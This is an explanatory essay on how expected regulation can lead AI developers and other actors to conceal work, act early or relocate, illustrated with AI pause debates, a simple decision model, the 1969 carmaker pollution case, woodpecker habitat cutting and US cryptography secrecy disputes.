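# Anticipated regulation as an incentive to conceal capabilities and work in stealth

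## The claim and the choices open to a developer who expects a rule

Anticipated regulation is a rule that a developer thinks may soon bind it. Such a rule can change what people do long before a legislature votes on it. A company that expects a ban may drop a project, hurry to finish it, or stop talking about it. Opponents of slowing down artificial intelligence often warn about the last of these. They argue that if governments threaten to restrict the work, developers will continue it in secret. The same argument applies to anything else that people can do in private and that a government might soon restrict.

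### Three versions of the claim

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this argument in 2023, in an online debate about whether governments should pause work on the most capable AI models. *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blog Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate, reprints Belrose's list of what would follow if only some countries paused. Illegal labs would appear in the pausing countries and train their models on hardware abroad to avoid detection. The researchers least concerned with safety would join companies based outside those countries, and many could work remotely instead of emigrating. Companies that stayed within the law would look for loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" (leading-edge) model. They might, for example, build a model that had fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but used them more efficiently.

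The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same point in two sentences of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper asks when it would be best to launch AI far more capable than humans, and it lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire. One is that the work continues underground, with less scrupulous developers, or in less cooperative states. Bostrom calls the possible backfires "many and quite plausible" but does not estimate how likely this one is.

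In December 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, raised a version of the claim that does not depend on a pause. He expects the leading AI companies to increasingly train models for use by their own staff without releasing them to the public. One of several reasons is that, if every release of a stronger model threatens the jobs of another group of workers, companies may fear a reaction from the government or the public that they could avoid by keeping the models internal.

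Belrose and Bostrom describe people who break or dodge a rule already in force. Patel describes companies that go quiet before a rule exists, whose risks are quite different. Someone who runs a secret training project during a ban risks severe penalties if an inspector finds it, so supporters of a pause can reply to Belrose that good enforcement would deter most of this. Whether governments could enforce a pause that well is a separate dispute. The reply does not address Patel's worry, because there is nothing to enforce before a rule exists. Silence at that stage is usually lawful and has few drawbacks. It may also delay the rule itself, since lawmakers tend to act on what they can see and the company is showing them less. But the benefit is uncertain. The rule may never pass, or may be mild, and then the company has given up customers and publicity for nothing.

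### What kind of rule, and what sets it off

Regulation, in the broad sense, is any binding requirement that a public authority sets and enforces. A ban forbids an activity outright. A moratorium, or pause, stops an activity or its funding for a time. Licensing allows an activity only for those who get permission first. A disclosure duty lets people act but requires them to tell a regulator or the public what they are doing.

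A single bill can combine these. The one Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department wrote safety rules, after which deploying such a system would require federal approval. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

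These rules differ a good deal in how much a developer stands to lose. A ban wipes out a project's whole value. A moratorium delays the project, which hurts the developer more if rivals in other countries keep working. It may also last longer than promised. *Pause For Thought* recounts that Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including bans on some genetic engineering. A developer who takes that history seriously will treat a pause as a possible ban. Licensing brings fees and delay, and the applicant has to show its work to an official who can say no.

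How much a disclosure duty burdens a developer depends on what the regulator may do with the information, though it looks like the lightest of these burdens. The FRONTIER Act, the main bill on frontier AI before the US Congress, would require model cards (documents that describe a model), incident reports and independent audits, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. A company that reported an alarming test result under such a law might be giving the government grounds to suspend its model.

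What a developer would want to hide also depends on what triggers the rule. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the Sanders-Casar bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Under such a rule, a developer would want to hide test results, and the easiest way to have nothing to report is to skip the test. Participants in the 2023 debate mostly had in mind a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Regulators measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs, so a developer would want to hide the size of the training run. Coverage under the FRONTIER Act would depend on how much a company spends on AI research and development, so a developer would be tempted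 to understate that spending in its accounts.

### Why American AI companies now expect rules

The elections of November 2026 gave these companies good reason to expect legislation. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, described AI as "poised to top the new Congress's agenda" in January. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, said Democrats plan bills on independent testing of advanced models and on companies' liability for harm. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim expected a law within the first few months of 2027 that would require testing and approval of the most powerful models. None of this is certain, because President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding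 his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has also been slow. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A company making plans in December 2026 could therefore face anything from no new law to federal approval of each new model.

### How a developer can respond

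Six responses are open to a developer in this position.

- Concealment means keeping a capability, result or project from regulators or the public, whether or not the law requires disclosure. A company might use its strongest model only in-house and never mention that it exists.
- Offshoring means moving work, staff or legal seat to a country where the rule does not apply. Belrose's remote workers, employed by a foreign laboratory, would be an example.
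- Relabelling means describing work so that it falls outside a regulated category, as when a laboratory designs a model to slip just under the legal definition of "frontier".
- Acting early means finishing, releasing or destroying something before a rule can apply to it. A laboratory might bring forward a training run so that it ends before a pause begins.
- Compliance can also start ahead of the law. A company might invite outside testers in a year before anyone obliges it to.
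- Lobbying aims at the rule itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated its own draft of an AI safety bill in Congress in 2026, as described by Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

A developer can pursue several of these options at once, but they conflict, because lobbying requires a company to be visible. When Anthropic's draft leaked, safety advocates attacked it as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and the company promised within days to rewrite part of it. A firm with Anthropic's access to lawmakers has some chance of making the coming rule less burdensome for itself, so it has less to gain from hiding. A small laboratory with no lobbyists does not have that option. If the incentive to conceal is strong anywhere, it is probably among developers who cannot influence the rule and expect to lose the most from it.

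Preparing to comply with expected regulation can make a company less open, even if it conceals nothing. WilmerHale advises AI companies to use the weeks before the new Congress to review their past dealings with government, check how they retain documents and prepare for inquiries. The firm also tells clients to think carefully before they make voluntary commitments, and to make sure that those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. This is sound legal advice, and a company that follows it may well say less in public about its plans.

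### Telling regulatory secrecy from other secrecy

Secrecy is normal in technical work, and much of it has nothing to do with regulators. Companies hide products from rivals and guard designs, source code and trained models against theft. Inventors keep quiet until they have filed for a patent, because in many countries publishing earlier forfeits the right to one. Researchers sometimes withhold a result because it would help somebody build a weapon. Start-ups often operate in stealth, meaning without public announcement, for commercial reasons. Fear of regulation can add to any of these motives, and the resulting secrecy looks the same from outside.

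Patel's essay gives several reasons why a company might keep a model to itself. The company may fear a government reaction, or the model may be too dangerous in public hands. Release also takes work on safeguards, interfaces and legal review, and a company racing to build the next model would rather spend the effort on that. Because any of these motives could lead a company not to release a model, counting unreleased models cannot show how much of the secrecy comes from expected rules. Answering that question requires evidence that would differ depending on the motive.

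The easiest way to check whether expected regulation causes secrecy is to look at timing. Secrecy should rise when the expectation rises, which usually happens when a government announces a plan, well before any law takes effect. The best test is an event that surprised people, and the 2026 elections come close. Hashim wrote the morning after that the sweep was bigger than almost anyone had predicted and that strong AI legislation was much more likely than it had seemed 24 hours before. Most rules develop more slowly, through drafts, hearings and rumours, so no single date marks when expectations changed. Even when there is a clear date, other events in the same week could explain a change in behaviour. Technology shares, for example, fell steeply two days after the elections, and a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne attributed the fall to fears that Congress would slow AI development and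 that the industry's huge spending would not pay off.

A comparison group helps with this. The idea is to find similar developers whom the rule would not reach and to see whether they changed too. Economists call the calculation a difference in differences:

effect of the expected rule = (change in secrecy among exposed developers) − (change in secrecy among unexposed developers)

Suppose, with invented figures, that developers who expect a rule withhold 20 per cent of their models before its announcement and 50 per cent afterwards, while developers the rule would not cover go from 20 to 40 per cent. The first group's rate rises by 30 points, but the second group's rises by 20 without any threat of regulation, so the method attributes the remaining 10 to the rule. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the announcement, which is a strong assumption in AI.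 The FRONTIER Act would cover only the biggest spenders, so smaller companies are the obvious comparison, but they have different rivals and less to steal. They may also suspect that the next law will cover them, and if they become secretive for that reason, the calculation understates the effect.

An internal memo in which a manager advises against publication because a regulator might react is direct evidence of motive, and stronger than any statistical pattern. But outsiders mainly get such documents through lawsuits, subpoenas and leaks, and people with something to hide tend not to write down why, so the absence of documents proves little. Public statements are less reliable. A company that keeps a model secret will prefer to call it caution. An industry fighting a bill has every reason to warn that the work will go abroad, whether or not any company plans to move, so actual moves are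 better evidence than threats. After voters approved more than 30 ballot measures against data centres in November 2026, Elon Musk remarked that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now", as Hashim reports. Musk also runs a rocket company, so he would have had commercial reasons to like the idea however the votes had gone.

If a rule, or the prospect of one, caused the secrecy, some of the secrecy should fade when the government repeals the rule or the bill fails. A quick return to openness is strong evidence that regulation was a cause, since rivalry and fear of theft would not end at the same moment. Continued secrecy is harder to interpret, because a company that has built a laboratory abroad will not bring it home at once, and staff may stay quiet out of habit.

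All of this evidence comes from cases that somebody eventually discovered. The number still hidden depends on the detection probability, the chance that a concealed activity will be discovered. Five known cases suggest a total of five or six if that chance is nine in ten, but about fifty if it is one in ten. For most technologies nobody knows the probability, so a short list of exposed cases is about as consistent with a great deal of concealment as with very little.

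## When hiding or acting early pays: a model, and a test on forest owners

The detection probability also matters to developers who are thinking of hiding a project. Their guess at it is one of six quantities in a simple model of that choice.

### A model of the choice

Suppose a developer has a new capability and expects a rule. If it discloses the capability, it gains a benefit B from customers, investors and recruits, but there is a chance p that the rule will then bind it, at a cost C. On average, disclosure is worth B − pC.

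If the developer hides the capability, it pays K for secrecy, for example in tighter security and higher wages for staff who cannot publish. There is a chance q that somebody finds out. In that case the developer bears the cost of the rule and also a penalty F for having hidden, so on average hiding is worth −K − q(C + F). Hiding pays when this is better than the value of disclosure, which is the case if

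pC > B + K + q(C + F)

The left side is the developer's expected loss from disclosure, and the right side is its expected loss from hiding, including the benefit it gives up. The table uses the invented values C = 100, B = 20, K = 10, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2.

| Situation | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for hiding (F = 0) | 60 | 50 | Hide |
| Penalty of 100 for hiding | 60 | 70 | Disclose |
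| No penalty, but the rule costs half as much for those who disclose | 30 | 50 | Disclose |

The top row describes the time before a law exists. Nobody has to disclose yet, so F is zero and the developer hides. A government can reverse the choice later by punishing concealment or, without any punishment, by promising a lighter rule to those who come forward. Programmes that reward self-reporting use an idea similar to the second approach.

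Collecting the terms in C gives a version that is easier to interpret:

(p − q)C > B + K + qF

Hiding lowers the chance of bearing the rule from p to q, here from 60 to 20 per cent. This is the developer's only gain, so hiding is never worthwhile if it does not lower that chance, however harsh the rule. The cost of the rule, C, matters just as much. With these figures and no penalty, hiding stops being worthwhile once C falls to 75. A ban is therefore much more likely than a reporting duty to make developers hide their work.

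Penalties have to be much higher when detection is difficult. At q = 0.2, any penalty above 50 makes disclosure the better choice. At q = 0.05, the penalty has to exceed 500, five times the cost of the rule, and a small company might go bankrupt before paying it.

The model assumes that a developer who is caught will certainly be subject to the rule, which is too pessimistic when the rule may never pass. If discovery only puts the developer back where it would have been after disclosure, the right side in the top row falls from 50 to 42, which makes hiding look even better. But F is rarely zero in practice, because officials and customers may distrust a company that hid something from them, even legally. The model also treats p as a number the developer cannot influence. That is reasonable for a small firm, but a large firm's announcement may itself prompt the legislature to act.

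### The ratchet effect

C can also change, because a regulator often decides how strict to be after seeing what firms can do. A firm that performs well may then get a tighter target, which economists call the ratchet effect. In the textbook example, a Soviet factory manager beat one year's quota, received a higher one the next year, and learned to produce slightly less than the factory could.

Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, models a version of this problem for pollution rules. A regulator announces a standard, and firms decide how much to spend on research to make it cheaper to meet. The regulator then revises the standard based on the results, and the firms compete for customers. A firm with no competitors has good reason to hold back its research, because any saving it finds may lead the regulator to tighten the standard.

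Competition can reverse the motive to hold back. A firm that can meet a strict standard more cheaply than its rivals may want the standard, because it will hurt the rivals more. Puller cites Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger energy rules. DuPont, a leader in substitutes for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, planned to stop making those chemicals ahead of schedule, and some analysts thought it hoped to speed up regulation that would hurt competitors. Holding back therefore works best when a whole industry does it, since any one firm might gain by not going along.

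In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and fitting pollution-control equipment. Time magazine reported that the department traced the delays back to 1953. Executives had allegedly called devices for 1966 models technologically impossible, then fitted them once outside firms had similar ones. According to The Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy*, a popular history of the case, the department also alleged that no company would introduce a device until the others agreed, and that the companies bought outsiders' patents to keep inventions off the road.

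Under a 1960 law, pollution controls became compulsory on new cars in California once a state board had approved two devices. This gave the companies a reason to fear a working device, because a carmaker that proved its own worked would have brought the requirement closer for all of them.

The companies settled in October 1969. The consent decree, reprinted in the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), forbade them to agree with one another to delay installing devices or to "restrict publicity of research and development" on them. The ban on restricting publicity suggests the government thought that silence about results was part of the problem. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) replaced that ban with a requirement that a company making such an agreement send the Justice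 Department a copy.

The case illustrates the ratchet effect but is weak evidence for it. The carmakers admitted nothing and there was no trial. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). In the private lawsuits that followed, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue, according to the 1973 ruling *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. The companies maintained that they had only pooled their research. Even if they did delay, fear of tighter rules may not have been the motive. Pollution devices cost money, and few car buyers would pay extra for cleaner air that everyone else would breathe too.

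### Why silence can give a firm away

Hiding a bad result works only if the regulator draws no conclusion from the silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that an alert audience would take silence as a sign of a bad result. Suppose five developers have systems with risk scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each can prove its score at no cost, and the regulator places heavier burdens on developers whose systems it believes are riskier.

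If all five stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, which is 3. The developers with scores of 1 and 2 look better if they publish, so they do. The remaining three now average 4, so the developer with a 3 publishes too. That raises the average of the last two to 4.5, the developer with a 4 publishes, and the regulator can work out that the remaining system scores 5. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked reliably, governments would hardly need disclosure laws, because they could infer what anyone who stayed silent was hiding.

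Full disclosure often fails, and a modest cost of disclosing is enough to prevent it. Suppose that proving a score costs the equivalent of 1.2 points, because audits are expensive or reveal trade secrets. The developers with scores of 1 and 2 still publish. The developer with a 3 would improve its standing by only one point, so it stays silent alongside the two riskier developers, and the regulator cannot tell the three apart.

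Unravelling also requires the regulator to know that a silent firm has something to disclose. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some firms may have no information, firms with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed ones. A developer that hid alarming test results looks the same to the regulator as one that never ran the test. When a project is entirely secret, the regulator does not know which firm's silence to interpret.

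People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In laboratory experiments published by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin in 2021, some participants could report a score or withhold it, and others had to guess it. The guessers did not lower their guesses enough when a score was withheld, so participants with poor scores gained by withholding them. A professional regulator would presumably be more suspicious, but suspicion is of limited use to an official who needs evidence before acting.

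### Two audiences

Regulators are seldom the only audience for a company's claims about its technology. To attract investment, a company has to persuade investors that its technology is powerful, but the same claim may persuade a regulator that the technology needs controlling.

Robert Gertner, Robert Gibbons and David Scharfstein analysed a similar problem in 1988, with a competitor in place of the regulator. In their model, a firm needs outside finance and knows its own prospects better than outsiders do. It wants investors to think it is strong, so that they offer better terms, but it may want the competitor to think it is weak, because high profits could attract a rival into its market. Investors and the competitor both see what kind of finance the firm chooses, so it cannot use that choice to give them different impressions. If the competitor's reaction would do enough damage, strong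 and weak firms choose the same finance, and neither investors nor the competitor can tell them apart. If a strong firm would gain from the competitor knowing the truth, it reveals its strength.

If a regulator takes the competitor's place, a strong firm may accept worse terms from investors to attract less attention from government. There is some evidence that firms do this with their accounts. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, petrol prices jumped and American oil companies faced political anger over their profits. Jerry Han and Shiing-wu Wang found in 1998 that oil refiners had used their accounting discretion to report smaller profits for that period. Companies usually want their quarterly results to look good, so fear of government action seems a likely explanation.

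A firm can also brief investors in private and say little in public. It then keeps much of the benefit B that it would lose by hiding from everyone, but each person it briefs might talk, which raises q. Firms that need outside money and expect new rules, as several AI companies do, have the most reason to try this.

### When the threat of a rule improves behaviour

Expected regulation can also make firms behave better. In a 2000 model by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, people who want a pollution law must first spend time and money organising and lobbying for it. If the industry voluntarily cleans up enough, these people have so little left to gain from a law that lobbying isn't worth it. The industry then avoids the law and cleans up less than the law would have required.

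They tested the idea on US data about toxic chemicals. Emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which presumably made the threat of a law greater. This is suggestive, but such states may differ in other ways that encourage cleaner industry.

The ratchet effect predicts the opposite, because good performance brings a tighter rule. The two predictions differ mainly in how hard they assume it is to impose a stricter requirement. In Puller's model, the regulator can already set a standard and revise it at will, so a firm that does well risks a stricter one. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett describe a time before any law, when its supporters still have to win a political fight and good conduct can persuade them not to start one. On that reasoning, a developer who expects a new statute has more to gain from visible good behaviour than one who already answers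 to an agency with wide discretion.

However, only conduct that outsiders can see will help prevent a law. A company could cut its emissions and still hide an internal study of the harm they had done.

### Forest owners and the woodpecker

Direct tests of the hiding model are rare because secrecy is hard to measure. Acting early leaves better evidence, especially when forest owners do it by cutting down trees.

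The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids harming a listed species, and for decades the government counted damage to the species' habitat as harm. But the restriction applied only where the species lived, so an owner could legally cut down a forest that would suit an endangered bird if none lived there yet. In a 1996 guide, the National Association of Home Builders told developers that the surest way to avoid trouble was to keep their land unfit for protected species, which it called the "scorched earth" technique.

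*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) looked for this behaviour among owners of pine forest in North Carolina, where the red-cockaded woodpecker is protected. The bird prefers to nest in pines more than 70 years old but will use younger ones, and it can feed among trees about 30 years old. It may travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. Under guidelines from 1985, an owner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. Estimates of the timber income lost on 200 acres ranged from $30,000 to $200,000.

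Their model of the owner's choice comes down to a short inequality. Cutting early pays if

g × d × L > E

Here g is the chance that woodpeckers will settle on the land, d the chance that the government will detect them, L the loss if it then forbids logging, and E the cost of cutting before the best time. With invented values of 20 per cent for g and 50 per cent for d, an owner who stood to lose $100,000 would cut early if doing so cost less than $10,000.

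A higher chance of being caught makes hiding less attractive, but it makes cutting early more attractive, because an owner who waits is more likely to end up under the restriction. A government that hires more inspectors may therefore reduce concealment but increase early destruction. Penalties do not enter the inequality for cutting early, because cutting an empty forest broke no law.

Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 privately owned plots, covering 1984 to 1990. Owners harvested 385 of the plots in that time. For each plot, they counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles to measure how likely the birds were to arrive. They then estimated how the number of colonies affected the chance of harvest, controlling for the age and value of the timber, tree species, site quality and type of owner.

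The estimated chance that a 50-year-old stand would be harvested over the period was 44.1 per cent with no colonies within 15 miles, 44.3 per cent with seven, and 50.9 per cent with 171, the average for the area where the birds were most common. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger, depending on the radius. Lueck and Michael think it more plausible that a few owners changed their plans drastically than that every owner cut slightly earlier. They calculate that if one owner in ten switched from cutting at 70 years to cutting at 40, the average would fall by three years.

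An increase of about seven percentage points was large for the woodpecker, even if it is not enormous in itself. Owners cut an estimated 5,090 to 15,144 extra acres of mature pine to avoid possible restrictions. Under ideal conditions, that land could have held 25 to 76 colonies. Most of the loss was in the Sandhills, the region with the most birds, where private land had held only 84 colonies in the early 1980s.

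The study has a comparison group, which most cases of expected regulation lack, because owners in the same state at the same time faced very different chances of restriction. But the effect was statistically significant only for colonies within 10 and 15 miles, not within 5, where the threat should be greatest. Lueck and Michael suggest that some of the closest plots were already restricted, so their owners could not cut. Areas with many colonies also lie mostly in the Sandhills, which may differ from the rest of the coastal plain in ways the analysis does not account for. Lueck and Michael also had no data on how detection varied from place to place, so they treated it as constant and could not test their prediction about better detection.

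A separate study by Daowei Zhang of Auburn University supports this, finding that owners were about 25 per cent more likely to cut when they knew or believed a colony was within a mile. The timing is clearer in a case from North Carolina. When state regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners rushed to dig ditches first, and in a few months in the spring of 1999 they drained 15 to 20 times as much as in a normal year. Lueck and Michael take that figure from a newspaper report, and some owners may only have brought forward drainage they had planned for later. Even so, a jump that large just after the announcement is hard to explain by anything other than the proposed rules.

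The forest owners in the woodpecker study had unusually little to lose by acting early. The best age to cut southern pine for timber alone is between 30 and 35 years. Owners who kept older trees mostly did so for hunting or scenery, and cutting those trees brought in more money from timber. A developer who would lose a lot by rushing, or might ruin a project that way, would probably respond less to the prospect of regulation.

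This does not show that the Act harmed the woodpecker overall, because the Act also stopped owners who already had birds from cutting their forest. Nobody knows how much of it they would otherwise have cut. Lueck and Michael say they cannot tell which effect was larger, but that counting only the protected land would exaggerate the Act's benefits.

### Owners who keep surveyors out

Some landowners hide a protected animal's presence instead of cutting early. Critics of the Act call the illegal version "shoot, shovel, and shut up", meaning the owner kills the animal, buries it and tells no one. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2004) describes a 1987 case in which a Florida development company killed two woodpeckers, then cut down and buried 200 of their nesting trees, to clear a site for 4,500 homes. Fines, court costs and work to replace the habitat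 came to more than a million dollars.

The lawful way to hide is to refuse permission for a wildlife survey. Amara Brook, Michaela Zint and Raymond De Young studied this after the government listed Preble's meadow jumping mouse, which lives in Colorado and Wyoming, as threatened in 1998. According to a research summary published by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), they wanted to test whether owners would get rid of the mouse or help it recover so that the government would take it off the list.

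Brook, Zint and De Young reported in 2003 that some owners had improved their land for the mouse and others had made it less suitable, and that the two roughly cancelled out. More than half of the respondents had refused a survey of their land or said they would refuse one. These were owners' own accounts, and people who had deliberately damaged habitat may have been reluctant to say so, even in writing.

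The hiding inequality explains why refusal should be so common. Owners spend nothing to turn away a biologist and face no penalty for it, and most gain nothing from letting one in. When B, K and F are all close to zero, owners do better by hiding whenever it makes restriction even slightly less likely. Refusal also does harm, because officials who do not know where the mouse lives cannot easily protect it or judge whether it still needs protection. An AI developer who skips a dangerous-capability test makes much the same choice.

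### Safe Harbor agreements

The best-known conflict over woodpecker protection involved Ben Cone, who owned 7,200 acres in North Carolina. In 1991 the US Fish and Wildlife Service restricted logging on 1,500 of those acres to protect 12 woodpecker colonies. A consultant valued the timber there at $2 million. Cone responded by clear-cutting other parts of the property where the birds might have moved next. He also cut his trees at 40 years old instead of 80. The government eventually tried to remove the motive for logging early.

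From 1992 the Fish and Wildlife Service became more flexible. It drafted guidelines that halved the area of old pine an owner had to keep for each colony. In 1995 it began the first Safe Harbor programme, in the Sandhills. An owner who joins agrees to look after the woodpeckers already on the land, and the government promises not to add restrictions if more arrive. States Newsroom's *Conservationists worry Endangered Species Act changes could threaten recovery efforts* (2026) reports that in Louisiana, biologists count the birds when an owner joins, and that number becomes the minimum the owner must maintain. If the population grows, the owner may remove the extra habitat, but must first give 60 days' notice so that officials can try to move the birds.

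The agreement reduces the loss L from birds that have not yet arrived to nearly zero, so owners have little reason to cut early. The count also gives the government information that many owners would otherwise withhold. The agreement is most attractive to people with few birds or none, because an owner who has been quietly sheltering several colonies would have to reveal them and accept a high minimum.

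Some evidence suggests that the softer approach worked. In the 2004 paper, Lueck and Michael used a survey of 530 North Carolina forest owners covering 1993 to 1997. Moving from an area with few woodpeckers to one with many lowered the age at harvest by only 0.72 years, compared with 2 years in a similar calculation for the 1980s, and the newer estimate was not statistically reliable. They suggest that the relaxed rules may have removed much of the incentive to harvest early, or that the survey, which had less detail about the timber, may have been worse at detecting the effect. Safe Harbor can explain only part of the change, since it did not exist for the first two years of the period.

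Some owners sell fallen pine needles as garden mulch, a business that suits the open forest woodpeckers like, so restrictions on logging cost them less. These owners did not cut early when there were many colonies nearby, and they may even have let their trees grow older. This supports the view that other owners cut early because of what the rule would cost them.

Safe Harbor depended on the threat that the Act would stop owners from cutting their trees. In July 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would no longer treat habitat destruction as harm under the Act. Karrigan Börk, a law professor at the University of California, told States Newsroom that landowners would then not need a safe harbour, because they could cut the trees anyway. The change could also revive the incentive to cut early. An owner who expects a later administration to restore the previous definition has a reason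 to cut before then, and can now fell even trees that woodpeckers already use.

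## Cryptography in the United States, 1975 to 2000

Encryption software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Its developers had more ways to respond to a threatened rule than forest owners who expect a restriction, because software, unlike trees, can easily be moved abroad, even by e-mail. Between 1975 and 2000, American researchers and companies tried most of these responses.

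The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and deciphers foreign communications for the US government. Unlike most regulators, which want developers to disclose more, it wanted cryptographers to publish less, because it feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break. A researcher who expected the NSA to gain new powers therefore had a reason to publish before the agency gained them.

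### Threats to researchers

Until the 1970s, the most advanced American cryptography was secret government work. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of a system that lets two people write to each other in secret without first exchanging a key. The NSA considered the technique classified, although it accepted that the two men had found it without access to secret material, according to an internal agency history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford Magazine.

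In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, received a letter from Joseph Meyer. The society had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium where his group would present more. Meyer warned that the society and the researchers might be prosecuted under the law on arms exports. He gave only a home address, but reporters from the magazine *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

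Hellman had already asked NSA staff which areas of research to avoid, but they would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but could not rule out prosecution. He said Stanford would defend Hellman but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer advised against letting Hellman's two students speak, because they were not employees and the university might struggle to justify paying their legal bills. In October Hellman presented the students' work while they stood on stage with him, and the government took no action.

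The researchers had a lot to lose by keeping quiet, since a scientist gets little credit for an unpublished discovery. The subject was also becoming too widely known to suppress. In August 1977 Scientific American described RSA, an encryption system named after its inventors, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for a copy.

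Inventors who wanted a patent were in a weaker position because they had to show their work to the government. In October 1977, a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later, the Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose the principles of the invention to anyone except federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason and no end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap device that scrambled telephone calls. After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle order that October. According to *Stopping Science* (Banisar, 1999), a critical history of the NSA's policy, the agency called the orders "mistakes".

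Only inventors who applied for a patent would have received a secrecy order, so the system gave inventors a reason to avoid the Patent Office, or to publish before officials could stop them. Nobody knows how many did so. The two orders became public only because their recipients objected, and anyone who obeyed an order completely would have left no public trace.

The NSA also took an interest in research grants. From 1977 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research, sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment but kept the right to decide which to fund. An early proposal by Rivest passed this review, and he used the money to help develop RSA. According to the NSA's internal history, the proposal's wording was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". Nothing suggests that Rivest was vague on purpose, but later applicants could see the advantage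 of vague wording.

In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to the NSF that publishing the probable results of new projects by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security. He proposed that the two men talk to the NSA about funding instead. Adleman protested, fearing that work paid for by the NSA would end up classified. The NSF funded him that December, on condition that he report any result that might need classification and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided.

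MIT objected to the same condition in Rivest's grant. It considered the clause unnecessary because it already sent all its cryptography papers to the NSA. It sent them to other experts for comment at the same time, so the agency had no chance to stop a paper before outsiders read it. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after the two sides agreed on different wording.

### The voluntary review scheme

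Inman asked an internal panel how to control publication, and it gave him three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or try voluntary methods. He first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it. According to the NSA's history, the bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom. Hellman thought such a law would have been hard to enforce. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers who could not publish freely would give a hundred talks before submitting a paper.

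In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was needed and partly because they thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

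Under the recommended scheme, an author would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would promptly return it with any requests for changes, cuts or delays, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal would have to comply, even if the appeal failed.

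By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It thought two of them had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. Cryptographers were then publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, so a substantial share of the field must have taken part. In the hiding inequality, the scheme kept the cost of disclosure, C, close to zero because review ran alongside the journal's own checks and the author had the final say.

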